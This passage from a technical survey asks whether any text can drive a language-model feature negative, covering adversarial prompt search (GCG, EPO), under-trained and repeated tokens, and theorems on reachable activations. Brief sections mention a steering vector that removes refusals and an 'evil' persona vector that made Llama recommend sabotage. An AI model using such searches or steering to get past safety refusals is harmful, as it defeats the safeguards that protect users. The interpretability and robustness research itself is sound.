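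Beam search builds a text from left to right. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested a version that keeps 128 sequences, samples 32 possible next tokens for each from the model's own predictions, and keeps the best 128 of the resulting 4,096 sequences. This method needs no gradients, and the sampling tends to keep the text fairly natural. But the search measures the feature at the last token, which changes at every step. If the feature responds to only one token, the search may keep appending that token when improving the earlier text would work better.

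### Using gradients to choose swaps

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to suggest changes and then tests them on real tokens. It starts with a prompt and computes the gradient g of the objective with respect to the embedding at each position. If E(a) is the embedding of the current token and E(b) that of a replacement, the predicted change in the reading is

g · (E(b) − E(a)).

A ten-token prompt with a vocabulary of 256,000 has about 2.56 million possible single-token swaps, so testing all of them at every step would be too slow. Instead, the method shortlists the tokens predicted to make the feature most negative and samples a few dozen swaps from that list. It runs the model on each resulting prompt, keeps the one where the feature is most negative, and repeats.

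The prediction is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. Cardoso and colleagues tested the predictions by sampling swaps from the 1,024 predicted to help most. Swaps near the top of this list were hardly more likely to help than those further down, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. So the gradient seems to be a poor guide to which swaps help, although it occasionally leads to a very good one. The predictions also underestimated how much punctuation and formatting tokens helped.

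GCG often gets stuck at a prompt that it can't improve with any of the swaps it tries. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation in the corpus. In 62% of comparisons, starting from text written by a language model gave better results than starting from random tokens.

### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

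Thompson and colleagues extended GCG to look for natural text as well as extreme readings. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), keeps eight prompts, each the best found so far for a different value of λ between 0.1 and 10. At each step it makes 32 copies of every prompt, each with one token swapped. It chooses the best of all 256 copies for each λ, so a prompt developed for one value can replace the one kept for another. Every 30 steps it discards all but one prompt, to help it escape dead ends. A full run of 300 steps tests about 77,000 prompts and took around 200 seconds on one GPU.

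In 60 runs of the search on one neuron of the model Pythia-12B, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could easily underestimate how strongly the neuron can activate. If one run in ten gets close to the extreme, there is a 35% chance that ten runs all miss it and a 4% chance that thirty runs do.

That neuron responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". EPO found prompts that combined several of them and activated the neuron more strongly than any text in a sample of 500 million tokens, even when limited to prompts with a fairly ordinary cross-entropy. A search could likewise find text with a more negative reading than any in the corpus, if several things that each lower the reading slightly never occur together there.

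The experiment closest to a search for negative readings used random directions in the residual stream, 50 at each of seven layers. A random direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, so raising readings along such directions is equivalent to lowering them. EPO reached more extreme readings than a scan of 100 million tokens. But when Thompson and colleagues counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the range of ordinary text of that length, the scan did slightly better, so EPO's more extreme readings came from unnatural text. A one-sided feature may also be harder to push negative than a random direction, whose readings tend to be symmetric.

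The Alignment Forum post applied a modified EPO to SAE latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. In GPT-2, the modified EPO found prompts that activated latents more strongly than any of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens. Those passages total only about 3 million tokens, so their highest activations were fairly easy to beat.

### Newer search methods

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared search methods on 205 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It added two variants of EPO. In one, GPT-4o periodically suggests new versions of the prompts. In the other, called inpainting, the search periodically keeps the tokens with the strongest activations and has a second language model rewrite most of the rest. The table shows how often each method beat the strongest example from a training corpus, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

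| Method | Share of latents on which it beat the corpus |
|---|---|
| EPO with inpainting | 96.9% |
| EPO | 95.1% |
| EPO with suggestions from GPT-4o | 94.9% |
| GCG | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 17.3% |

GPT-4o did badly on its own, even though it had the strongest corpus examples and a description of each latent. This suggests that someone guessing what to write may also fall well short of the feature's most extreme value, even if they know what the feature means.

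Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, starts with beam search and then makes swaps, choosing half by gradient and half from the model's predictions. It keeps three groups of prompts and reserves at least one place for each, so one early success can't crowd out the others. On 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT found a higher activation than GCG for 70.4%, EPO for 78.6% and beam search for 84.0%.

GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents in Cardoso and colleagues' comparison but lost to it on 92.4% in Graham and colleagues'. This is probably because Graham and colleagues excluded unnatural text, which is most of what GCG produces, while Cardoso and colleagues counted all text and ran GCG on six separate prompts. Cardoso and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to whether any text can produce a given reading.

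When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG, activations fell as the penalty grew, even though the penalty might be expected to help by steering the search away from dead ends in gibberish. Three raters also found the penalised prompts no easier to interpret. For a claim about reachability, it therefore seems best to search without the penalty first and add it only if that search succeeds.

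### What changes on the negative side

These benchmarks scored each search by dividing the activation it reached by the highest activation in the corpus. The same kind of ratio, using the corpus minimum, can be misleading for a feature that is rarely negative. If the corpus minimum is −0.2 and the search reaches −1, the ratio is 5, but −1 is tiny for a feature that often reaches 30. Comparing the result with τ and with the feature's usual positive values is more informative.

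The success rates may not apply here either. Graham and colleagues left out latents that were active on fewer than one token in 100,000, and the negative side of a one-sided feature may be rarer than that. For the latents they kept, there was plenty of text for a search to imitate. Suppose a feature goes negative only after one particular phrase of three tokens. A vocabulary of 256,000 allows about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ such phrases, and if two correct tokens have no effect without the third, a search that swaps one token at a time gets no sign of progress until it finds the whole phrase.

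A good starting point matters more in such cases. The search could start from the texts with the lowest readings in the corpus, or from text that activates latents whose directions point partly away from u. For neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues have a language model describe what causes negative activations, separately from positive ones, using only an interpretation of the neuron's weights. A researcher could write a starting prompt from that description without needing a corpus.

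Interference can also lower a feature's reading, but it requires several overlapping features to be active on the same token. The Alignment Forum post describes trying to do this with a latent for legalisation and one for Wonder Woman. Prompts written by hand in a few minutes activated the two only on different tokens. EPO produced a prompt that activated both strongly on the same token, though below their maximum values and only with a very low fluency penalty. Cardoso and colleagues found that some pairs of latents seemed mutually exclusive, especially when both responded to narrow patterns. Pairs worked when one latent responded to a specific token and the other to a broad topic. This suggests that a text designed to lower a reading through interference should combine several broad properties, such as subject, language and style, with one well-chosen token at the end. It also means that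 adding up every negative overlap in a dictionary would greatly overestimate how much interference can lower a reading.

### Images that minimise a unit's activation

Researchers who study image networks have long generated images that minimise a unit's activation, as well as images that maximise it. The minimising images might show what inhibits the unit, but if a ReLU follows the unit, training doesn't require strongly negative values to mean anything. Many of these images also make no sense to people and look unrelated to the images that excite the unit, particularly when the unit represents something complex.

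The objection about ReLU is weaker for language models because most use smoother activation functions, such as GELU or SiLU, whose output still varies for slightly negative inputs. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) tested whether models use this variation. It set only the negative pre-activations to zero in a small set of neurons that respond differently to similar inputs, and the models became much worse at grammar tests and at predicting text. Doing the same to a much larger number of other neurons left grammar largely intact.

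But these functions also flatten out. GELU gives about −0.16 for an input of −1 and almost exactly 0 for an input of −5. Text that makes a neuron's input as negative as possible may therefore have less effect through that neuron than text that makes it slightly negative. A search on a neuron should aim for a range of input values, not just the minimum.

In text, as in images, the negative side of a feature may not mean the opposite of the positive side. Wieciech and colleagues had judges read ordinary text from the two sides of a latent, and the judges almost never found opposites. A prompt found by searching for the feature's lowest value is even less likely to look like the feature's opposite, so how the prompt looks is poor evidence of whether the search worked.

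### Tokens that were rare in training

Some tokens are so rare in a model's training data that the model never learns to handle them. This can happen because developers usually build the vocabulary from a separate, smaller dataset. A username that is common in that dataset can get its own token but hardly appear in the training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these under-trained tokens.

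Training barely changes the input embedding of a token that never appears, except that some training methods gradually shrink it towards zero. A very short embedding therefore suggests that a token is under-trained. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, Land and Bartolo instead compare each token's embedding with those of tokens known to be unused. They then try to make the model repeat each of the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious. A token counts as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

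The confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. There were 49 in GPT-2 Medium, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. For OLMo, a model with public training data, the warning signs correlated closely with how often each token had appeared in training.

Under-trained tokens are promising candidates for making a feature negative. Most transformers rescale each layer's input, so even a tiny embedding can have a full-sized effect, in a direction that training did little to shape. Land and Bartolo didn't measure features, so whether these tokens produce unusual readings is untested. Trying a few thousand of them would take little compute. A search that picks tokens using the model's own predictions would almost never try them, because training makes their predicted probabilities very low.

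Some tokens can't come from any text. Land and Bartolo find them by converting each token to text and back, and checking whether the same token returns. A sequence can fail this test even if each of its tokens passes. If a search puts the token "chess" directly before the token "board", the tokenizer may convert the resulting text to the single token "chessboard". The original sequence is still reachable in the sense used here, because the unmodified network accepts it, but nobody can produce it by typing.

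### Repeating one token

Repeating a token hundreds of times also produces unusual activations, even if the token is common. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the cause to the way models treat the first token of a text. In many models, the first attention layer marks this token, and a few neurons in a later layer then add very large values to its activation. As a result, later tokens attend strongly to it, which seems to help the model write fluently.

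The first attention layer can't easily distinguish a long repetition of one token from a first token. It computes a weighted average of vectors from the current token and the ones before it. At the first position, the average includes only that token's vector. After 500 repetitions, nearly all the vectors are identical, so the average is almost the same as at the first position. If four other tokens came first and all the weights were equal, they would contribute only 4/504 of the average, or 0.8%. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the repetition continues, the model's representation of the last token approaches that of the same token on its own.

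In Llama 2, the length of the activations grew with the number of repetitions until it was close to that of a first token. Setting the responsible neurons to zero greatly reduced this length. Yona and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral. Repetition can therefore produce activations far outside the usual range, but it changes many features at once. Searches can also arrive at repetition by accident. In the Alignment Forum post, some of the strongest prompts for a latent that responds to "quite" were mostly repetitions of that word.

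### What counts as success

A search succeeds, in the narrow sense, if the text it finds gives a reading below −τ in the unmodified network. The researcher should run that text again by itself at full numerical precision, because searches often use 16-bit numbers to save time. In the common bfloat16 format, numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart, so rounding can change a coordinate of that size by up to 2. A search that tests tens of thousands of prompts may select one whose low reading is partly due to rounding error. If the claim is about text that somebody could type, converting the prompt's tokens to text and back should also give the same tokens.

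The reading should also be below the corpus minimum, because otherwise the search has found nothing more negative than the scan did. It helps to run the same search on a few dozen random directions for comparison. If the search lowers most of them by seven standard deviations but lowers the feature by only two, the feature is harder to push negative than a typical direction. If it lowers the feature by seven as well, the feature is no harder to push negative than the others, even if ordinary text rarely makes it negative.

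Finally, the negative reading should affect the model's output much as steering would. The found text differs from ordinary text in many ways, so comparing the model's outputs on the two would show little about the effect of the reading. A better test is to run the model on the found text twice, once unchanged and once with a multiple of u added to bring the reading to zero. The difference between the outputs is the effect of the negative reading in that text, and it should resemble the effect of steering ordinary text from zero to the same negative value. If bringing the reading to zero changes nothing, the strange output has some other cause.

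### Misleading successes

The large values at the first position can make a reading very negative whatever the token. Short prompts and tests of single tokens are especially prone to this. Starting the prompt with fixed text avoids most of the problem. To check whether the position is responsible, a researcher can place the found text after an ordinary paragraph and see if the reading returns to normal. In the Alignment Forum post, odd word fragments dominated the start of the prompts for a different reason. Gemma assigned them a high probability as first words, so the fluency penalty favoured them. Adding the usual opening of a chat solved this.

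Repetition produces the same large values far from the start, so the search has to check the activation's length as well as ignore the first position. The table shows made-up readings, measured from the origin, before and after rescaling each activation to a typical length of 100.

| Text | Activation length | Reading | Reading after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 100 | −3 | −3 |
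| Long repetition | 1,000 | −30 | −3 |
| Text from a successful search | 110 | −22 | −20 |

The repetition appears to lower the reading by a factor of ten, but later layers rescale the activation before using it, and the rescaled value along this direction is similar to that of ordinary text.

A negative reading can also come from another feature whose direction overlaps with u. A probe corrects for such overlaps, so it can reveal this. If the projection onto the representation vector is −8 but the probe gives a value near zero, the search has probably found text that activates something else. Such text doesn't show what the feature's negative side means, but it may still change the model's behaviour, because a later layer that reads along u receives −8 whatever the source.

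## What a failed search does and does not prove

Suppose τ is 1 and a search for text that makes a feature negative gets no lower than −0.4. The unmodified network produced that value on a real token sequence, so the feature's lowest reachable value is at most −0.4, but we don't know how much lower it is, if at all. A failed search therefore gives only an upper bound on the lowest reachable value, and further searching can lower that bound but not raise it.

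Claiming that no text reaches −τ requires a lower bound on the feature's value, which usually has to come from the network's weights. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023), a study of prompting, uses searches to show that some outputs are reachable and the weights to show that others are not. The table applies both methods to a feature, with τ = 1.

| Lowest reading found | Lower bound from the weights | Conclusion |
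|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | −50 | Some text makes the feature negative |
| −0.4 | −0.8 | No text makes it negative |
| −0.4 | −50 | Unknown |

After a failed search on a real language model, the last row is the likely outcome, because good lower bounds are hard to get.

### Rare sequences can still be numerous

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. If only one in 10³⁰ made a feature negative, about 10⁶⁴ sequences would still do so, but a random sample of a trillion sequences would have about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of containing any of them.

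Searches that use gradients do much better than random sampling, so this calculation doesn't give their chance of success. A failed search is stronger evidence that no suitable text exists when the search would be more likely to find such text. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that suitable text exists. If the search would find it 95% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If the search would find it 10% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 47%.

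One can estimate how often the search succeeds by running it on readings known to be reachable, such as the highest readings in a corpus, without giving it the texts that produced them. But these are probably easier targets than the negative side of a one-sided feature, since somebody has already found texts that reach them.

A failed search proves only that the sequences it tried do not make the feature negative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a researcher can try every single token, and on a small model perhaps all 2.5 billion pairs, but the 125 trillion sequences of three tokens are too many to try.

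### Each text has its own activation

One can also try to prove something about the whole set of activations that texts produce, instead of testing texts one at a time. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different token sequences almost never give the same activation at their last token. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output.

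The proof uses the squared distance h(θ) between the last activations of two fixed sequences, as a function of the network's weights θ. A transformer with a smooth activation function such as GELU is built from real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point, so h is also real-analytic. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area.

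One choice of weights that gives the two sequences different activations is enough to rule out the first case. If the sequences differ in their last token, the weights can pass the embeddings through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy information from the position where they differ. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of making the two activations equal. There are finitely many pairs of sequences, so the probability that any pair has equal activations is also zero.

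Training doesn't change this. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it to zero volume. The exceptions involve rounding, activation functions that aren't smooth, or deliberate choices such as giving two tokens the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. Two activations can still come very close, as they do for the long repetitions that Yona and colleagues studied.

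Injectivity makes it possible to recover a text from its activations. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, takes the activations at one layer for every position. It tries tokens at the first position until one gives the right activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. For a text of T tokens, it makes at most T times the vocabulary size attempts, and usually far fewer, because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, averaging 28 seconds each.

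The 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens almost surely give 10⁹⁴ different activations, but the feature could be positive on all of them, so this doesn't show that any sequence makes it negative.

### Steered activations that no text reproduces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no text makes the unmodified model produce a steered activation r + λv, where r is the original activation and λv is a multiple of the steering vector v.

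For a random v and a single steered position, the theorem holds because finitely many texts give finitely many activations, and so finitely many differences between two activations. Some text produces r + λv only if λv exactly equals one of those differences, and a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of that. The theorem also covers steering at many positions, where earlier edits can affect later activations. In that case, Mishra and colleagues apply the real-analytic argument to the distance between a steered activation and a natural one.

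In practice, v is often a difference of class means, which is computed from the model's own activations and so isn't random. With only one example per class, v would be the difference between two natural activations, and adding it to one would give exactly the other, so the theorem requires at least two examples per class. Since v is still a real-analytic function of the weights, finding one choice of weights for which the steered and natural activations differ is again enough.

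The proof also assumes that the examples vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every example of a class. The second assumption fails for the many models that put the same marker at the start of every text. The conclusion probably still holds, since the proof needs only one suitable choice of weights and other choices should be available.

Someone could also choose v to turn one natural activation into another. Mishra and colleagues prove that if the same vector is also added at the next token, the match almost surely fails at that token, so no text would reproduce the whole series of steered activations.

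They tested this on three small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. One of their steering vectors was a persona vector, which changes a model's character, and this one made it evil. When they asked Llama how to get ahead quickly in a career, it normally recommended setting goals, building skills and meeting people, but it recommended sabotage when they added the persona vector.

Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on the steered activations of ten such questions. SipIt had recovered the questions from their ordinary activations, but in every model it failed to match even the first token from the steered ones. They then took the token with the nearest activation at each position. This mostly rebuilt the original question, and in the career example the match was exact. Given the rebuilt question, Llama gave its normal advice.

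SipIt assumes the text has as many tokens as the original prompt, so Mishra and colleagues also tried longer prompts. For a different vector, which stops models from refusing requests, they put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the question. With 32 or more examples, Llama often behaved as if steered, but its activations had moved further from the steered ones. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly. In another test, Llama copied out a steered answer word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

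These tests show that a model can produce the same output from different activations. Mishra and colleagues are right that success with steering doesn't imply that a prompt could do the same. They report that a model hardened by latent adversarial training, which trains against altered activations, resisted a simple prompt attack but not steering. But they also claim that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour. The theorems don't establish this, because they are about activations, and different activations can lead to the same next token.

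### Missing a point and missing a half-space

A feature is negative for every activation a with u · (a − c) < −τ, and these activations form a half-space. A steered activation is a single point, so a set of activations can exclude a steered activation in that half-space and still include many other points there.

The same is true of numbers. No fraction equals −√2, but every positive fraction has a negative counterpart, and some fractions, like −14142/10000, are very close to −√2. The set of fractions that are zero or greater also doesn't include −√2, and it has no negative members. Knowing that a set doesn't include −√2 therefore doesn't help to decide whether it has negative members.

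The theorems also apply to positive and negative readings alike. Raising a chess feature from 0 to 8 while the model reads a recipe gives an activation that almost surely no text produces, but ordinary passages about chess may well give a reading of 8. The theorems therefore don't rule out positive readings, and for the same reason they don't rule out negative ones.

Finding the token nearest to a steered activation doesn't test whether any token has a negative reading. Suppose an experimenter steers a token's reading from 0 to −8, so that the steered activation is 8 away from the original. Another token has a natural reading of −7 but differs from the steered activation by 20 in other directions, so its distance is √(20² + 1²), or about 20. The search therefore returns the original token, with a reading of 0, and misses the one whose reading is within 1 of the target. Similarly, adding 64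 examples to a prompt changes the activation in many directions, so the total distance can grow even if the reading moves towards its target. Reporting every candidate's signed reading would be more informative here than reporting distances.

Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches and the effects of rounding to later work, though their results held up in a version of Llama with weights rounded to 4 bits. Rounding makes exact matches possible in principle, but they are still very unlikely for an arbitrary vector. With 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, there are up to 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ possible activations, and 10⁹⁴ sequences can produce only a tiny fraction of them. By contrast, about half of the possible activations have a negative projection on any given direction.

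### A lower bound from the weights

An attention head gives a simple lower bound, because its output is a weighted average. In the notation of Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, the output at position i is

bᵢ = w₁Va₁ + w₂Va₂ + … + wᵢVaᵢ,

where aⱼ is the head's input at position j, V is a matrix of trained weights, and the attention weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The head's contribution along a feature direction u is then the same weighted average of the numbers u · Vaⱼ. An average can't be lower than its lowest member.

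In the first layer, each input aⱼ comes from the embedding of one token. In many current models, a token's position affects only the attention weights, so u · Vaⱼ is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. A researcher can compute all of these numbers, and no text of any length can make the head contribute less than the lowest of them.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with values of +0.9, −0.05 and −0.3. A text that gives them weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 receives a contribution of 0.18 − 0.025 − 0.09 = 0.065. No weights can give less than −0.3, and a text that consists only of C gives exactly −0.3, so this is the lowest reachable contribution. With τ = 0.2 it counts as negative, but with τ = 0.5 no text can make the contribution negative. If C were very rare in ordinary text, a corpus might contain no contribution below −0.05.

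With more than one head, the sum of their lowest values is a valid lower bound, but there may be no text that reaches it. The table includes a second head.

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| C | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The lower bound is −0.3 − 0.4 = −0.7, while the lowest value from repeating a single token is −0.1, using C. To get close to −0.7, a text would have to contain both A and C, with head 1 attending almost only to C and head 2 almost only to A. Whether any text does this depends on how the heads compute their attention weights. A bound on the full reading must also add the contribution of the last token's own embedding and subtract the projection of the zero point.

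### Why the bounds loosen with depth

From the second layer on, the input at each position depends on all the text up to that point, so a token no longer has a single fixed value. A researcher has to work out a range for each quantity and assume that all the worst cases can happen together. Suppose an earlier layer computes a number s between −1 and 1, and two later components add s and −s to the reading. Their sum is always 0, but bounding them separately gives a minimum of −2. Such errors accumulate over the layers. Splitting the range of s into small pieces reduces the error, but the number of cases grows quickly when there are thousands of such quantities.

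A cruder bound works at any depth. Jiang and Haghtalab use the fact that normalisation limits the length of each layer's input, which limits how much the layer can add to the residual stream. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and normalisation rescales them to a length of 64. If each head can turn a vector of that length into at most 32 units along u, then 32 heads in each of 32 layers could lower the reading by up to 32,768. This bound is too loose to be useful for a feature whose usual values are around 30. A reading taken after rescaling can't fall below −64 at any depth, because the vector's length is 64, but that bound is still too loose to rule out much.

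Any useful bound has to take into account that inputs are tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that transformers of the usual design can produce any activation if one can choose the input vectors freely. A layer of this design computes x + f(LN(x)), where LN is the normalisation and f is the rest of the layer. To get an output y, one needs an x that satisfies

x = y − f(LN(x)).

The length of f(LN(x)) is at most some number M, so the right-hand side is always within ‖y‖ + M of the origin. It therefore maps a large enough ball into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some x in the ball solves the equation. Repeating the argument for each layer covers the whole network.

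Unconstrained input vectors can therefore make a reading in the residual stream arbitrarily low. This doesn't conflict with Mishra and colleagues' result, because their inputs are token sequences, of which there are finitely many. Jiang and Haghtalab note that their theorems don't directly apply to prompts.

Sometimes a layer's contribution along u has a lower bound that holds whatever the earlier layers do. Suppose that everything the layer adds along u comes from GELU neurons whose output vectors have positive projections on u. GELU never falls below about −0.17, so if the projections add up to 0.5, the layer's contribution is at least −0.085. Real models rarely meet this condition. Gated neurons can contribute with either sign, and in a layer with thousands of neurons, many will have slightly negative projections. But checking which components can add large negative amounts along u would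 at least show where a negative reading has to come from, and so what a search should try to activate.

### Control theory and prompts

Control theory, a branch of engineering, studies which states a system's inputs can put it in. Bhargava and colleagues apply it to a prompt of k tokens placed before a fixed text, and ask which outputs the prompt can make an attention head produce at the fixed text's positions.

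Without the prompt, the head has some output at position i, part of which may be perpendicular to the desired output. The prompt has to cancel that part. Bhargava and colleagues prove that it can't if the perpendicular part is longer than

k · e^α · σM / g,

where σ is the most that the head's value matrix can stretch a vector, M is the greatest length of the prompt's embeddings, α is an upper limit on the attention score of a prompt token, and g is the sum of the exponentials of the fixed tokens' scores.

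This threshold rises with k, so the theorem can exclude fewer outputs when the prompt is longer. If the fixed tokens' embeddings also have length at most M, the perpendicular part has length at most σM, and the theorem can exclude an output only when k · e^α is less than g. With g = 10 and α = 2, the prompt can be only one token long.

The same reasoning bounds the sign of a head's contribution when part of the text is fixed. The fixed tokens receive at least g/(g + k · e^α) of the attention. Suppose that in the first layer the fixed text alone would contribute 0.5, and that the lowest value of any token is −0.3, as in the three-token example. With the same g and α, the bounds are as follows.

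| Prompt tokens | Smallest share kept by the fixed text | Lowest possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 0.06 | −0.25 |

A fixed text can thus keep the contribution positive if the prompt is very short, but this protection disappears as the prompt grows.

Bhargava and colleagues also searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that make a chosen token the most likely next token after a Wikipedia passage. They used Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B, all from 2023.

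| Chosen token | Share of cases in which a prompt worked |
|---|---|
| The actual next token | Over 97% |
| One of the 75 the model considers most likely | At least 85% |
| Any token, chosen by rank at random (Falcon 7B) | 46% |

These results are closer to the question about negative features than those on exact matches, because a token is the most likely one whenever its score is higher than all the others, which is true in a whole region of activation space. Among the randomly chosen tokens that the search could reach, unlikely tokens didn't need noticeably longer prompts than likely ones. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. So a model almost never doing something on ordinary text is weak evidence that no text can make it do so.

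Bhargava and colleagues' search failed to reach the remaining random targets with ten tokens. They call these targets unreachable, but a failed search does not prove that. It might be possible to tell from the model's weights whether some of them can be reached. The model scores each token by multiplying the final activation by that token's output vector. If one token's output vector is the average of two others, its score is always the average of their scores, so it can never be higher than both.

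Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate what is reachable by sampling prompts instead of searching for them. They note that a model's prompts can produce only a countable set of outputs, so they replace exact targets with a tolerance and divide the range of outcomes into N bins. To have confidence 1 − δ of hitting every bin that has a probability of at least p, one needs about

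ln(N/δ) / p

samples when p is small. For the sign of a feature, there are two bins, below −τ and the rest. With δ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, about 3,700 samples are enough.

The guarantee doesn't cover bins with a probability below p. If one sequence in 10³⁰ makes a feature negative, sampling would need nearly 4 × 10³⁰ sequences. Cheng and colleagues say that a target missing from the estimate is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ, but this holds only for targets with a probability of at least p. The result is a bound on frequency, like the 3/n bound for a corpus, and it applies only to the distribution of prompts that the researcher chose to sample.

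Cheng and colleagues asked three models for stories at given levels of formality and, for up to five turns, told each model how far off it was. When the first prompt contained five examples, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B could cover the full range of formality from at least 90% of starting points, but SmolLM3 3B could not. The researchers had checked by hand that some input could produce the levels they requested, so SmolLM3's failure is evidence about the prompts they sampled. A different prompt might still have reached the missing levels.

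## What follows for generalisation and robustness

If some text can make a feature negative, anyone who can send the model a prompt may be able to trigger the model's response to negative values. Otherwise, only people who can alter its activations can trigger that response.

### What training leaves open

Suppose a later layer should output 2a, where a is a feature's reading, and a is never negative in the training data. Each function in the table fits that data perfectly.

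| Function | a = 3 | a = 0 | a = −1 | a = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 6 | 0 | −2 | −20 |
| 2·ReLU(a) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice the size of a, ignoring its sign | 6 | 0 | 2 | 20 |

All three also have the same loss on new text of the same kind, so ordinary evaluation can't distinguish them.

But training favours some of these functions over others. Many developers use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. A ReLU neuron that computes v·ReLU(wa) has the right slope if vw = 2. The penalty v² + w² is then smallest, at 4, when both weights are √2, and the neuron computes 2·ReLU(a). Computing 2a for negative readings too takes a second neuron, which raises the penalty to 8.

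This result depends on the layer having a nonlinearity and on the penalty including constant terms. A layer without a nonlinearity can compute 2a with a single weight, but it can't compute 2·ReLU(a). If the penalty leaves out constant terms, as it often does, a neuron can switch off at a = −10 instead of at 0 for the same penalty, while another constant corrects the output. The response would then fall to −20 before levelling off.

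Sharing weights with other features also constrains how the network responds to a negative reading. Suppose the output should be a + s, where s is the reading of a second feature and neither a nor s is negative in training. One neuron that takes both features as input has a weight-decay penalty of about 2.8, while two separate neurons have a penalty of 4, so weight decay favours the shared neuron. If a is then −1 while s is 3, separate neurons would give 3, but the shared neuron gives 2 because the negative reading subtracts from the second feature's contribution, which never happened in training.

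Smoothness constrains the response when the reading is slightly negative, but much less when it is very negative. If the response is 0 at a = 0 with a slope of 2, and the slope changes by at most 1 per unit, the response at a = −1 must lie between −2.5 and −1.5. At a = −10 it can be anywhere between −70 and 30.

So the training data don't determine how the network responds to negative values of the feature. The architecture and the training method narrow down the possible responses, at least near zero, but they don't ensure that the response is sensible.

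### How networks behave outside their training data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that ReLU networks with many more weights than they need, trained by gradient descent, approach linear functions along any direction from the origin. This rules out wild oscillation far from the data. It is consistent with both 2a and 2·ReLU(a), because the slope along −u can differ from the slope along u. The paper also concludes that such networks, despite their regular behaviour, extrapolate badly on most nonlinear tasks.

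In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs that differed more and more from the training data. The predictions drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data.

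The proposed explanation is that the later layers respond mainly to a few directions. Activations from familiar inputs lie mostly along these directions, but activations from unfamiliar inputs do so less, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output.

This is less reassuring about negative readings than it seems. If a layer multiplies activations by a matrix W, then W(−u) = −Wu, which has the same length as Wu. A layer that responds strongly to u therefore receives an equally strong signal from −u, and only a nonlinearity can discard it. Text that makes a feature negative might still weaken the signal in other ways, for example by filling the activation with content that later layers ignore.

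Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to the general pattern. When they attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, its predictions moved away from the constant and its activations grew at every layer. They suggest that the attack aligns activations with the network's weights. A search for text with an extreme reading also optimises its input, so its results may resemble this exception more than the general pattern. In the other exception, random pixel noise made a model that estimates age from photographs predict higher ages, possibly because it had learnt to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

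There is little evidence from text. Only one of the eight datasets, a set of Amazon reviews, contained text, and its unfamiliar inputs were reviews by new reviewers. To strengthen the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so predictions on these reviews would probably have been closer to the constant even if the reviewers had not been new.

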